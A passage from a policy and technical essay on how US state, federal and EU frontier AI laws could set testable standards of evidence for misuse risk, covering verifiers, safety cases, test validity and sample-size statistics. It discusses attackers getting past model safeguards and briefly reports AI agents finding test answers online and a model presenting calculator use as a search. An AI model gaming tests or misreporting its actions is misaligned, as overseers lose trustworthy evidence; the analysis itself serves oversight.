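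Suppose a detailed test protocol costs $20 million more to develop than a phrase like "state of the art", but saves $1 million in expert and legal fees at each release. It would recover its extra cost after 20 releases, which would take about twelve months if seven companies each had three major releases a year. If new models make the protocol obsolete after six months, it will have covered only ten or eleven releases, and the vague phrase would have been cheaper.

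These figures are invented, and they leave out the harm from wrong decisions. Whether a protocol prevents or allows a catastrophic release matters far more than the $20 million or the savings on lawyers. But the calculation does show that how strong the argument from speed is depends on how quickly tests expire, and different parts of a standard expire at different rates. A set of virology questions may be useless within a year, while a requirement to state the comparison group, or a decision about who bears the burden of proof, could last for decades.

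Kaplow's comparison also depends on someone eventually giving the vague standard specific content. For example, a court decides that driving at 70 was unreasonable on a wet road, and other drivers, or at least their lawyers, learn from the decision. The state AI laws mostly lack this step, because a judge can decide whether a company departed from its own framework without considering whether its biology tests were good enough. Europe's Article 55 is closer to a standard in Kaplow's sense, because the Commission can find that an evaluation fell short. Other companies will learn from such a finding only if the Commission publishes its reasons.

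### Companies know more than officials

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) explains why a government might have companies write their own plans. A regulator can intervene at three stages. It can tell companies what to do, such as installing a particular piece of equipment. It can set a result, such as a limit on pollution, and let companies decide how to achieve it. Or it can require companies to plan, by identifying their own risks and choosing controls. Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning requirements make most sense where companies differ too much for one set of instructions to suit them all and officials can't easily measure the result.

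Food safety is one of their main examples. Processors have to work out where contamination could enter their production lines and control those points, because an inspector can't test every fish and doesn't know each factory as well as its managers do.

Frontier AI fits this description well. Companies build their models and safeguards differently, nobody can measure an annual probability of catastrophe, and the people who understand a model best usually work for its developer. Singer and colleagues give this as a reason for SB 53's design, which relies on companies to devise their own risk management and on government bodies to verify their claims.

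But food inspectors can learn from failures. They can test some of the fish, and when people fall ill, investigators can often trace the cause and make the factory change its plan. An AI regulator can't wait for a pandemic to find out which company's biosecurity plan was weak. Coglianese and Lazer recognised that companies' interests can diverge from the public's, so officials need a way to check that the planning is serious. For frontier AI, that check has to rely on evidence gathered before anything goes wrong, and SB 53 leaves that evidence largely to the companies.

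Governments can also acquire some of the missing knowledge by hiring experts. Michael Chen, a contributor to *Trust but Verify*, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. Experts also join AI companies, and another contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

### Fixing a bad test in law

If the Legislature had barred companies in 2025 from releasing any model that outscored the median expert on a virology question set, it would have banned most models, including many with good safeguards, because models soon passed that mark. If it had instead adopted the fixed list of 1,000 dangerous requests, companies would have tuned their filters to that list, and a company that passed could have cited its compliance whenever somebody found a way around its filter. Under the 2025 drafts of SB 813, a certificate based on a poor test would have helped a developer in court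 against the people its model injured.

Fathom, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 813, relies heavily on this argument. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and wants a competitive market of verifiers instead. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likewise praises a federal bill because it would license verifiers rather than put detailed technical standards into law.

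They are right about statutes, which legislatures amend slowly. But under the June version of SB 813, the commission would have published its standards separately from the statute, dated each one and revised them regularly. Another advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, supported the bill for this reason. The final version also has a sensible protection against a bad test becoming a legal shield. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, the fact that the model was audited is relevant but not conclusive. Legislators could have kept both the commission and this clause.

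### The limits of agencies

The usual solution is to let an agency set the details, but an agency can make only the rules that a legislature authorises. Under SB 813 as enacted, California's Government Operations Agency sets requirements for evaluators but cannot set what a model must achieve. New York's new office has a broader rulemaking power, but that power may not cover requirements for models either.

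Federal agencies also have less room to interpret an open standard since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress required only "adequate" testing, an agency that read this as a trial with 150 participants would have to persuade a court that its reading was the best one. Congress can reduce this risk by expressly giving the agency discretion to define the term, but its members would have to agree to do that.

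Rulemaking is also slow, and companies can challenge the result. The Chamber was entitled to ask for notice, comment and judicial review, since standards that determine whether a company can sell its main product shouldn't come from an informal committee. An agency can limit the delay by putting the stable parts of the standard, such as the burden of proof, in a formal rule and listing the current tests in guidance.

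Capacity is a harder constraint, even for the European AI Office. A state agency would compete with AI companies for the same specialists while paying government salaries.

### Bargaining

Politics explains much of what the other reasons don't. SB 813 lost its commission between June and September 2026. The testing science did not get worse in those months, so its immaturity can't be the main reason for the loss.

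In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as the compromise that followed, requiring transparency rather than imposing regulatory control. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they had complied with their own safety protocols. The auditor would have had access to whatever material it reasonably needed, and the results would have gone to the attorney general. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), changes after the bill first passed the committee addressed "opposition concerns". The enacted law has no audit requirement.

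New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit clause, as did two other California bills from 2025, one on companion chatbots and one on bias in health care. By July 2026, according to the Assembly committee, no independent audit requirement for AI had become law in California, despite numerous attempts.

These bargains can be defended because the alternative was often no law at all. A legislature that insisted on a complete evidentiary standard in 2025 might still be negotiating. SB 1047 included an audit requirement and never took effect. SB 53 passed without one, New York and Illinois copied most of it, and Illinois then added an audit requirement with the public support of OpenAI and Anthropic.

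Still, the clauses that opponents most want to remove are often the ones that would let an outsider discover a problem. A company can accept a duty to "manage" catastrophic risk if it also decides what managing means, but letting an auditor read its internal test results is a much bigger imposition. Vague language helps a bill pass because each side can expect the law to be read in its favour later, and under the state laws a decision that proves one side wrong may never come.

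### Who could write the standard

Companies could set the standard themselves. They have the knowledge, they can update a test in a week, and the state laws already refer to "industry-consensus best practices". The Trump administration has largely favoured this approach. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Tam's summary of a law-firm article, says the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards include a document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Voluntary commitments can establish common practice before any legislature is ready, and they would be useful if companies agreed to report tests in the same way. But a company that loses money by being cautious shouldn't decide how much doubt about mass casualties is tolerable.

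Standards bodies, which the Chamber prefers, are better protected against influence by any single company. Their committees include many specialists, and their standards can be used across borders, which would answer TechNet's complaint about a patchwork. The main difficulty is that, by the Chamber's own description, they develop consensus "over many years", while models change every few months. Companies also employ many of the experts who would sit on the committees. These bodies are well suited to slower-moving matters, such as how to design a human trial or document a test, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths a society should risk.

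Licensed private verifiers are the most developed alternative. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that perform poorly.

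Relying on outside verifiers would bring in expertise that governments struggle to hire. But companies might choose the most lenient verifier, and the government's main defence is to measure each verifier's results. That works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that one of a careless verifier's clients causes a disaster, and a 0.2% chance for a careful verifier. After five years, the careless verifier still has about a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 99% for the careful one. The government would have to judge verifiers on something else, such as smaller incidents or how often a second evaluator finds what the first one missed. It would then need its own view of what good evidence looks like, even though it had hoped to leave that question to the verifiers.

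### The federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that under section 112, a federal AI centre would license IVOs, and large developers would have to retain one. The verifier would check the developer's compliance with the law and assess whether its framework was adequate. The Illinois audit, on its natural reading, does not include that second task.

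The two representatives and several colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill, as summarised by BillTrack50, "large" frontier developers would undergo annual independent audits of whether they follow their own frameworks. "Very large" developers, which have higher revenue and spending, would also need a licensed IVO to continuously assess whether their frameworks, governance, monitoring and mitigations "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", in the words of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

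The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is unusual in defining what risk is acceptable. Mitigation must be adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. The bill tries to state an outcome, and its standard applies to the risk itself rather than to the company's paperwork.

The definition could also permit large risks. Suppose a verifier expects a model to save 10,000 lives a year through medical research, but estimates a one-in-1,000 chance each year that it causes a disaster killing a million people. That risk averages 1,000 deaths a year, so a verifier who compared only averages would approve the model. Buhl and colleagues' example objective allows a one-in-ten-million annual chance of an event with 1,000 deaths, and the model's risk would be 10,000 times that limit. Another verifier might give catastrophes extra weight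 and refuse approval. The definition doesn't specify which verifier is right, or what evidence either would need for its estimates of lives saved and lost.

The bill's supporters see this flexibility as its main strength. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A critic on the forum LessWrong is less confident about the government's role in *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. That matters because a licensing system needs officials who can recognise a bad verifier. The existing federal centre has already changed its name twice, and in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected the centre's capacity and independence.

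LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the agenda.

### California's second attempt

California has returned to the idea of a state standard. On 18 September, nine days after SB 813 became law, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) in response to a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked other companies. The order moved the deadline for the IVO criteria forward to May 2027 and asked for advice on stronger laws. One option was to have IVOs verify companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments under standards that an IVO itself had found adequate, so the evaluator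 would choose the standard as well as apply it.

In November, the Government Operations Agency gave different advice in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it prepared with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Hadfield. The report recommended that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Independent testing would be mandatory during training, development and deployment. Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The experts also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies.

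This is the most promising division of labour available. Somebody accountable to the public should decide how much risk is acceptable and who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, while specialists are better placed to design the tests. But the gap could easily reappear between the state's standard and the verifier's procedure. If the state required only that a model not materially help novices build biological weapons, without specifying the kind of attacker it had in mind, two licensed IVOs could choose different studies and reach opposite findings.

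| Who writes the standard | Best suited to | Main weakness | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Updating tests quickly | They profit from lenient answers | Voluntary commitments, and references to industry practice in state law |
| Standards bodies | Common methods and reporting | Consensus can take years | State frameworks must describe how they use existing standards |
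| Licensed verifiers | Turning a goal into current tests | Clients may prefer lenient ones, and rare disasters reveal little about quality | Voluntary in California; mandatory only in federal proposals and the November recommendations |
| A state agency | Acceptable risk and the burden of proof | Limited staff and legal authority | Recommended in California, with no legislation yet |

The recommendations are not binding until the Legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers, which are both easier to write into a bill than a standard of evidence.

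California may also have limited time to act. The LessWrong critic notes that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from passing new laws on frontier AI transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. If Congress revived and passed the bill before California acted, federally licensed verifiers could decide what evidence is adequate, and the state might no longer be free to require its own verifiers.

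## Turning a legal duty into a claim that can be tested

Whoever writes the standard, whether a state agency or a licensed verifier, will first have to turn the duty to "manage" a risk into a claim that test results could contradict.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes part of the way toward turning a legal duty into a testable claim. A company that signs it develops scenarios in which its model could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and sets measurable tiers of risk. But the company writes the scenarios itself, and its estimate may be a single word such as "moderate", which no test result can contradict unless someone has defined it.

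### Filling in the blanks

A testable claim about misuse has to name the harm, the actor, the route to harm, the model version with its tools and safeguards, the conditions of use, and the level of risk that would breach the duty. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting test results, covers much of the same ground, and also has evaluators explain how a score relates to consequences in the real world. The invented duty about novices might become specific like this:

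| Part of the claim | Choice in this example | What a different choice would change |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A biological attack that kills more than 50 people | Smaller attacks take less skill, so a lower figure would bring in more kinds of help |
| Actor | One person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 | A trained biologist would need help with different things |
| Route | Making a known pathogen | Stealing one takes different skills and calls for different tests |
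| Model | Version 3, with web search, filters and account bans | More tools or weaker filters could let the model give more help |
| Conditions of use | Anyone can open an account, for six months after release | If people could download the model, they could remove its safeguards |
| Level of risk | At most 20 additional expected deaths a year, compared with novices who have only the internet | A comparison with other AI models, like the one for Beam, could let a more dangerous model pass |

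The description of the novice comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which works through a similar claim for an imaginary developer. The figure of 50 people and the comparison with the internet follow California's SB 53. The limit of 20 deaths is invented. "Expected" deaths are an average over what might happen, so a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 20,000 people counts as 20 expected deaths a year.

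The model version is the easiest of these to get wrong. A product name like "Gemini" covers many versions, and a company may test an early one because the final one isn't ready. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are exploring ways to confirm that later changes haven't altered a model's abilities much, but these aren't yet reliable. If the evaluator tested a different version from the one on sale, the report should say so and explain why the result still applies.

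### Ability, safeguards and practices

This example is a claim about safeguards, because the company accepts that its model could help a novice and argues that the safeguards prevent it. A simpler claim, about ability, would be that the model can't help a novice even with its safeguards off. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats these as two different arguments, and a company needs the one about safeguards once its model has the dangerous ability. In biology, several companies can no longer claim that their models lack the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that major developers released some recent models with stronger safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices.

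Claims about a company's practices, such as "the company ran every test that its framework promised", are another kind of claim. Practices affect whether safeguards work, since an account ban protects nobody if staff don't enforce it. But a company can follow its framework without showing that its safeguards are adequate, as the company whose filter blocked 994 of 1,000 requests did.

A claim about safeguards needs test results from before and after a company applies them. Bowen and colleagues showed why in tests of four models that are now old. On a set of chemistry questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored between 70% and 75%, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half, and o1 and Gemini complied with fewer than 15%.

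GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores, so someone who saw only those scores would have treated the two models as equally dangerous. Compliance rates alone would also have been misleading, because they were similar for o1 and Gemini, even though o1 knew much more chemistry and would be a bigger problem if people got past its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues couldn't get versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated underlying knowledge from questions harmless enough for the models to answer.

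For an open-weight model, the test result without safeguards matters most. Paskov and colleagues criticise Meta for testing whether its open-weight model Llama 3 complied with harmful requests without testing what happens once somebody removes the safeguards, which further training can do cheaply. The Code of Practice deals with this fairly well. It requires a company's report to the AI Office to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the model "fully elicited", meaning after a serious effort to bring out everything it can do.

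### Is the result valid?

Researchers sort the ways a test can mislead into types of validity, but they don't agree on the labels. Paskov and colleagues treat construct validity as part of external validity, while *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "internal validity" for something close to what others call construct validity. A standard would do better to spell out the questions about how a test could mislead than to require "validity", which readers may interpret differently.

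A test has construct validity if it measures the ability named in the claim. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes that are easy to score but only loosely related to that ability. For example, an AI system might help novices write longer, more fluent laboratory plans, and markers might reward the fluency even though the plans wouldn't work.

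Scores can also be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to ability. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which AI agents found a test's answers online, which inflated their scores. In other cases, faulty tools caused more than half of an agent's failures, or the evaluators counted a refusal as a failure. Falsely low scores are more worrying in safety testing, because a model that refused to answer, or whose search tool crashed, can look like a model that doesn't know the answer. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want evaluators to read the logs of what the agent did at each step, as well as the final scores.

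The best evidence for construct validity would be a comparison with the real thing. For example, researchers can compare the output of a system that detects eye disease from photographs with the judgement of eye doctors, as Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) discuss in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Evaluators can't stage a biological attack to make such a comparison. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that the traits that might let an AI system escape human control also lack a gold standard. Evaluators have to settle for indirect support, such as checking that a score rises and falls with other tests of the same ability and doesn't simply track general knowledge.

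A result may lack internal validity, meaning that it isn't true even within the test, because a model's score can change with the wording of a question or between runs. Evaluators can address this by repeating the test with different wording, assigning participants to groups at random, checking that the model didn't see the answers in training, and using a large enough sample.

External validity is whether a result holds outside the test. A trial with novices may understate the danger because it lasts a few weeks, whereas a determined attacker has a year. It may also overstate the danger because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, the organisers supply things an attacker would have to find alone, such as a laboratory, materials and a clear goal. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* also cautions that laboratory evaluations may miss the complexity of real weapons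 development. An evaluator should list how the test differs from the situation in the claim, and say whether each difference probably makes the danger look larger or smaller.

Making a result reproducible usually means publishing the data and code, which is a bad idea for a test of dangerous biology. The evaluator can instead share them privately with a second evaluator or a regulator. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss grading errors. If the markers had misgraded 5% of the answers, there would be a 77% chance that none of the five was misgraded. The Office can ask for more samples.

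### When failing a test means something

Evaluators can't ethically ask novices to make a biological weapon, so they use proxy tasks, such as growing a harmless virus or answering questions about laboratory problems. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that failure on a proxy is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. For example, if an attack requires growing a virus, a person who can't grow a harmless one even with the model's help can't carry out the attack.

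Success on the proxy is a reason for concern but not proof of danger, because a person who can grow a harmless virus may still fail at any of a dozen later steps.

The condition is hard to meet because it fails if an attacker has even one way around the proxy. If an attacker can pay someone to do the laboratory work, the novice's own failure at that work is weak evidence that the attack would fail. The Frontier Model Forum gives another example, in which one model might be good at producing ideas but bad at practical details, while a second model has the opposite strengths. Each would fail a test that required both skills, but an attacker could use the two models together.

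Evaluators can make a proxy more reliable by choosing one clearly easier than the real task, or by simulating a longer stretch of the attack so that less depends on picking the right obstacle. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators who understand the threat as well as an attacker could justify a proxy for human misuse. They are much more doubtful about AI systems that act on their own, since these might reach a dangerous result by a route that no human would take and that doesn't require the tested skill.

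### Putting the argument in writing

A valid result still has to support the claim. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) says that system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, give test results and safety conclusions but rarely explain explicitly how the results support the conclusions. A safety case is meant to provide that explanation. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which covers cyberattacks, aims to make explicit the argument already implicit when companies rely on evaluations.

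The writer starts with the main claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each is small enough for evidence to support. A simplified safety case for the novice claim, based on the structure that Clymer and colleagues use, would look like this:

- The model will add no more than 20 expected deaths a year.
  - Novices who try to make a known pathogen are the only ones to whom the model gives much help.
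  - Getting past the safeguards would cost a novice about 40 weeks.
    - The requests used in testing are the ones that an attacker would need to make.
    - The testers who attacked the safeguards are at least as skilled, well funded and motivated as a novice attacker.
    - The model and its safeguards work the same way after release as they did in the test.
  - If the safeguards get weaker, the company will notice and fix them within a month.

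A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can now point to the line that seems wrong. For instance, someone who thinks attackers will steal a pathogen can accept the 40-week figure but should dispute the line about who gets help from the model.

### The objection that it is only paper

Engineers in older industries use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that exists to approve a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues connect it to criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. If a company asks its staff to argue that its model is safe, they'll look for evidence that it is, and a neat hierarchy of claims can make thin evidence look thorough.

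The example by Clymer and colleagues shows how this could happen. Their developer is imaginary, so the lack of data is understandable, but at several points the only evidence given for a claim is "expert assessment". A real company could support the same claims with the opinions of its own employees. Clymer and colleagues do at least acknowledge that their risk calculation relies on assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative".

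Feakins and colleagues reply that paper safety comes from doing safety cases badly, and that AI researchers have borrowed the document but left out most of the process. Engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until the system is retired. The argument that an aircraft is safe to fly rests on the many careful decisions its designers made, and only partly on the fact that it didn't crash in testing. An AI developer should likewise explain what it did in training to reduce the danger, and not just report that testers found nothing wrong at the end.

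Records of careful decisions will probably help less with AI than with aircraft. Engineers can usually predict how a change to a wing will affect the plane, but as Barnett and Thiergart note, AI developers don't know what a model will be able to do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. The records are still useful, but for now the safety argument will depend heavily on the tests.

Barnett and Thiergart's own proposal addresses thin evidence more directly. Developers would have to publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, and outside experts would review the justifications. If a justification was inadequate, development would have to stop. That is drastic, and few legislatures would accept it. Mukundan and colleagues, who write about AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants, suggest milder consequences that would also work well for frontier AI. The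 organisation could collect more evidence, withdraw the claim, or narrow the permitted use. A company that couldn't support the novice claim for the general public might still be able to support it for hospitals and universities whose staff it had vetted.

Greenblatt's worry is a good reason not to let a company approve its own safety case, but a weaker reason to do without safety cases. A company that releases a model based on some benchmark scores is also making an argument, and outsiders find it harder to criticise that argument when it isn't written down.

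### The assumption that carries the most weight

Not every line in a safety case matters equally, and a calculation can show which ones matter most. Clymer and colleagues estimate the yearly risk as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of serious attempts a year, *D* is the harm from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on it, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time different attackers are willing to spend. The integral is just the average chance of success. The risk that the model adds is *R* with the model minus *R* without it. Safeguards reduce the risk by wasting attackers' time. In a simplified version, someone who spends 50 weeks on an attack, 40 of them getting past the safeguards, has the same chance as someone who spends 10 weeks with an unprotected model.

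The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten novices a year make a serious attempt, and a success would kill 10,000 people. Eight give up after 10 weeks and two keep going for 50. With only the internet, the eight who give up early have no chance, and the other two each have a one-in-2,000 chance. With the unprotected model, a novice's chance is one in 1,000 after 10 weeks, one in 500 after 20 and one in 100 after 50.

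| Situation | Expected deaths a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10 | – |
| Model without safeguards | 280 | 270 |
| Safeguards that cost 40 weeks | 20 | 10 |
| Safeguards that cost 30 weeks | 40 | 30 |

If the safeguards really add 40 weeks to an attacker's work, the model adds 10 expected deaths and the company meets the limit of 20. The model would still be within the limit if the estimate of either how many people attempt an attack or the deaths per attack were too low by half. It would also be within the limit if the chance of success with the unprotected model were 50% higher. But if the safeguards add less than about 35 weeks, an error of one eighth, the claim is false.

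So the evaluator should spend most of the effort on the 40-week figure, which is also the one most likely to change after release. A few dozen testers may need months to get past the safeguards. Once the model is public, thousands of people will try, and one of them may post a method that any novice can copy. The time needed then falls from 40 weeks to almost nothing, and the model adds as many as 270 expected deaths a year, as if it had no safeguards.

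Clymer and colleagues deal with this by having testers keep attacking the safeguards after release and giving the company a month to fix whatever they find. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the limit after such a method appears, because a novice needs time to use it. A month is therefore quick enough in their example, but it would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days.

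The company and the evaluator can agree before release on what would defeat the claim:

- A tester with a novice's resources gets the model's full help in less than 35 weeks.
- Somebody publishes a way past the safeguards that a novice could follow, and the company doesn't fix it within a month.
- Someone steals the model's weights, since a thief can run the model without filters or account bans.
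- New evidence shows that the model gives substantial help with another route, such as stealing a pathogen.

The Code of Practice already requires something similar, because a company's report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If the report gives a figure like 35 weeks and a tester gets through in 20, the company will struggle to dismiss that result as an unusual case.

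## How much evidence is enough

Even when a claim is specific, an evaluator still has to decide how much to test. Suppose a company claims that fewer than 1% of dangerous requests get past its safeguards, and an evaluator tries 200 such requests. Even if the model refuses every one, 200 is slightly too few to strongly support the claim.

### What a clean test shows

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails 1% of the time would show no failures in 200 trials about 13% of the time.

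To turn this into an upper bound, the evaluator picks a risk of error, α, and finds the failure rate at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = α, so *p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

With α at 5%, the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Chance of missing a flaw that appears once in 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
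| 200 | 1.5% | 67% |
| 299 | 1% | 55% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | Almost zero |

The 95% confidence level means that a model whose failure rate is at or above the bound would produce a clean record at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before anyone tested it.

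The same reasoning works when there are a few failures. The filter that blocked 994 of 1,000 dangerous requests passed its company's 99% rule. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from the US government's standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The filter scored exactly 99.4% on the company's list. For the wider set, six failures in 1,000 give an upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate, so the test doesn't show that the filter blocks 99% of such requests. To show that, the filter would have had to block at least 996 of the 1,000, and the company would have had to draw its list at random from the wider set.

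### Why real tests support less

The formula treats every trial as new information. But evaluators often write prompts by taking a few dozen templates and varying the wording, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the average size of a group of similar prompts, and ρ measures how alike the results are within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If 299 prompts come in groups of ten and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The prompts are then worth about 157 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Bandana Kaur warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that this shortcut is approximate, and recommends modelling the groups directly.

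The correction can be much larger. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, collected 8,830 responses by reusing the same 350 prompts across different models and settings. With a ρ of 0.171, those responses were worth only about 1,716 independent ones, and the published margins of error were about 2.3 times too narrow. The correction did not change the direction of any main effect. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) grouped attack prompts by meaning and found that standard methods can overcount the independent ones by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

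Attackers cause a different problem because they learn from each refusal and change their approach. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial by Kaur's count. If ten teams attack the safeguards independently and all of them fail, *n* is 10 and the upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is 26%. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 campaigns, all unsuccessful.

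Test prompts also differ from what people ask in practice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer, had a new model write a replacement, and counted the misbehaviour. They compared this with the company's usual collection of prompts that had caused trouble before. Among misbehaviours whose real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual prompts, which is little better than chance.

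Predictions made by replaying conversations can also be wrong. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that 1.7 in 100,000 responses would involve "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2 in 100,000, about 21 times the prediction, mostly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the method was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

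Simulated deployment also can't reliably find very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A run of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Hardly any ordinary users are trying to grow a virus, so a claim about misuse still needs testers who behave like attackers.

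### Tasks with several steps

Evaluators sometimes split a dangerous task into steps and test an AI agent separately on each one. Google's Gemini 1.0 models, for example, failed all ten runs at each step of a four-step task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such a record would show about an agent that keeps trying.

The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, the record supports the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a step as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that limit for only ten attempts. Both figures hold at 97.5% confidence and assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a step in real use than when evaluators placed it there,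 which the test doesn't check. An evaluator who reports only "no successes in 40 runs" leaves out these details, which a regulator needs to know.

### Small rates and large numbers

An acceptable failure rate also depends on how much people use the model. Suppose an evaluator runs 29,956 independent trials without a failure, which supports a failure rate below one in 10,000. If people send the model 50 million requests of that kind a year, the result is compatible with almost 5,000 failures a year. That might be tolerable for rude answers, but not for usable instructions for making a pathogen.

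In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast bad behaviour that a test may be too small to reveal. They estimate how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, then track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they try more queries. Their forecasts extend to up to 1,000 times more queries than they tested. This is useful for a company moving from a small trial to a public release, but the forecast extrapolates from the kinds of query that the evaluators thought to try.

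### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Someone who already suspected that a model was dangerous should need more reassurance than someone who didn't. Kaur handles this by comparing two hypotheses. Under the first, the model is dangerous and fails at rate *p*. Under the second, it is acceptable and fails at a lower rate, *rp*. Kaur mostly sets *r* at one half. A clean record of *n* independent trials multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

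Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

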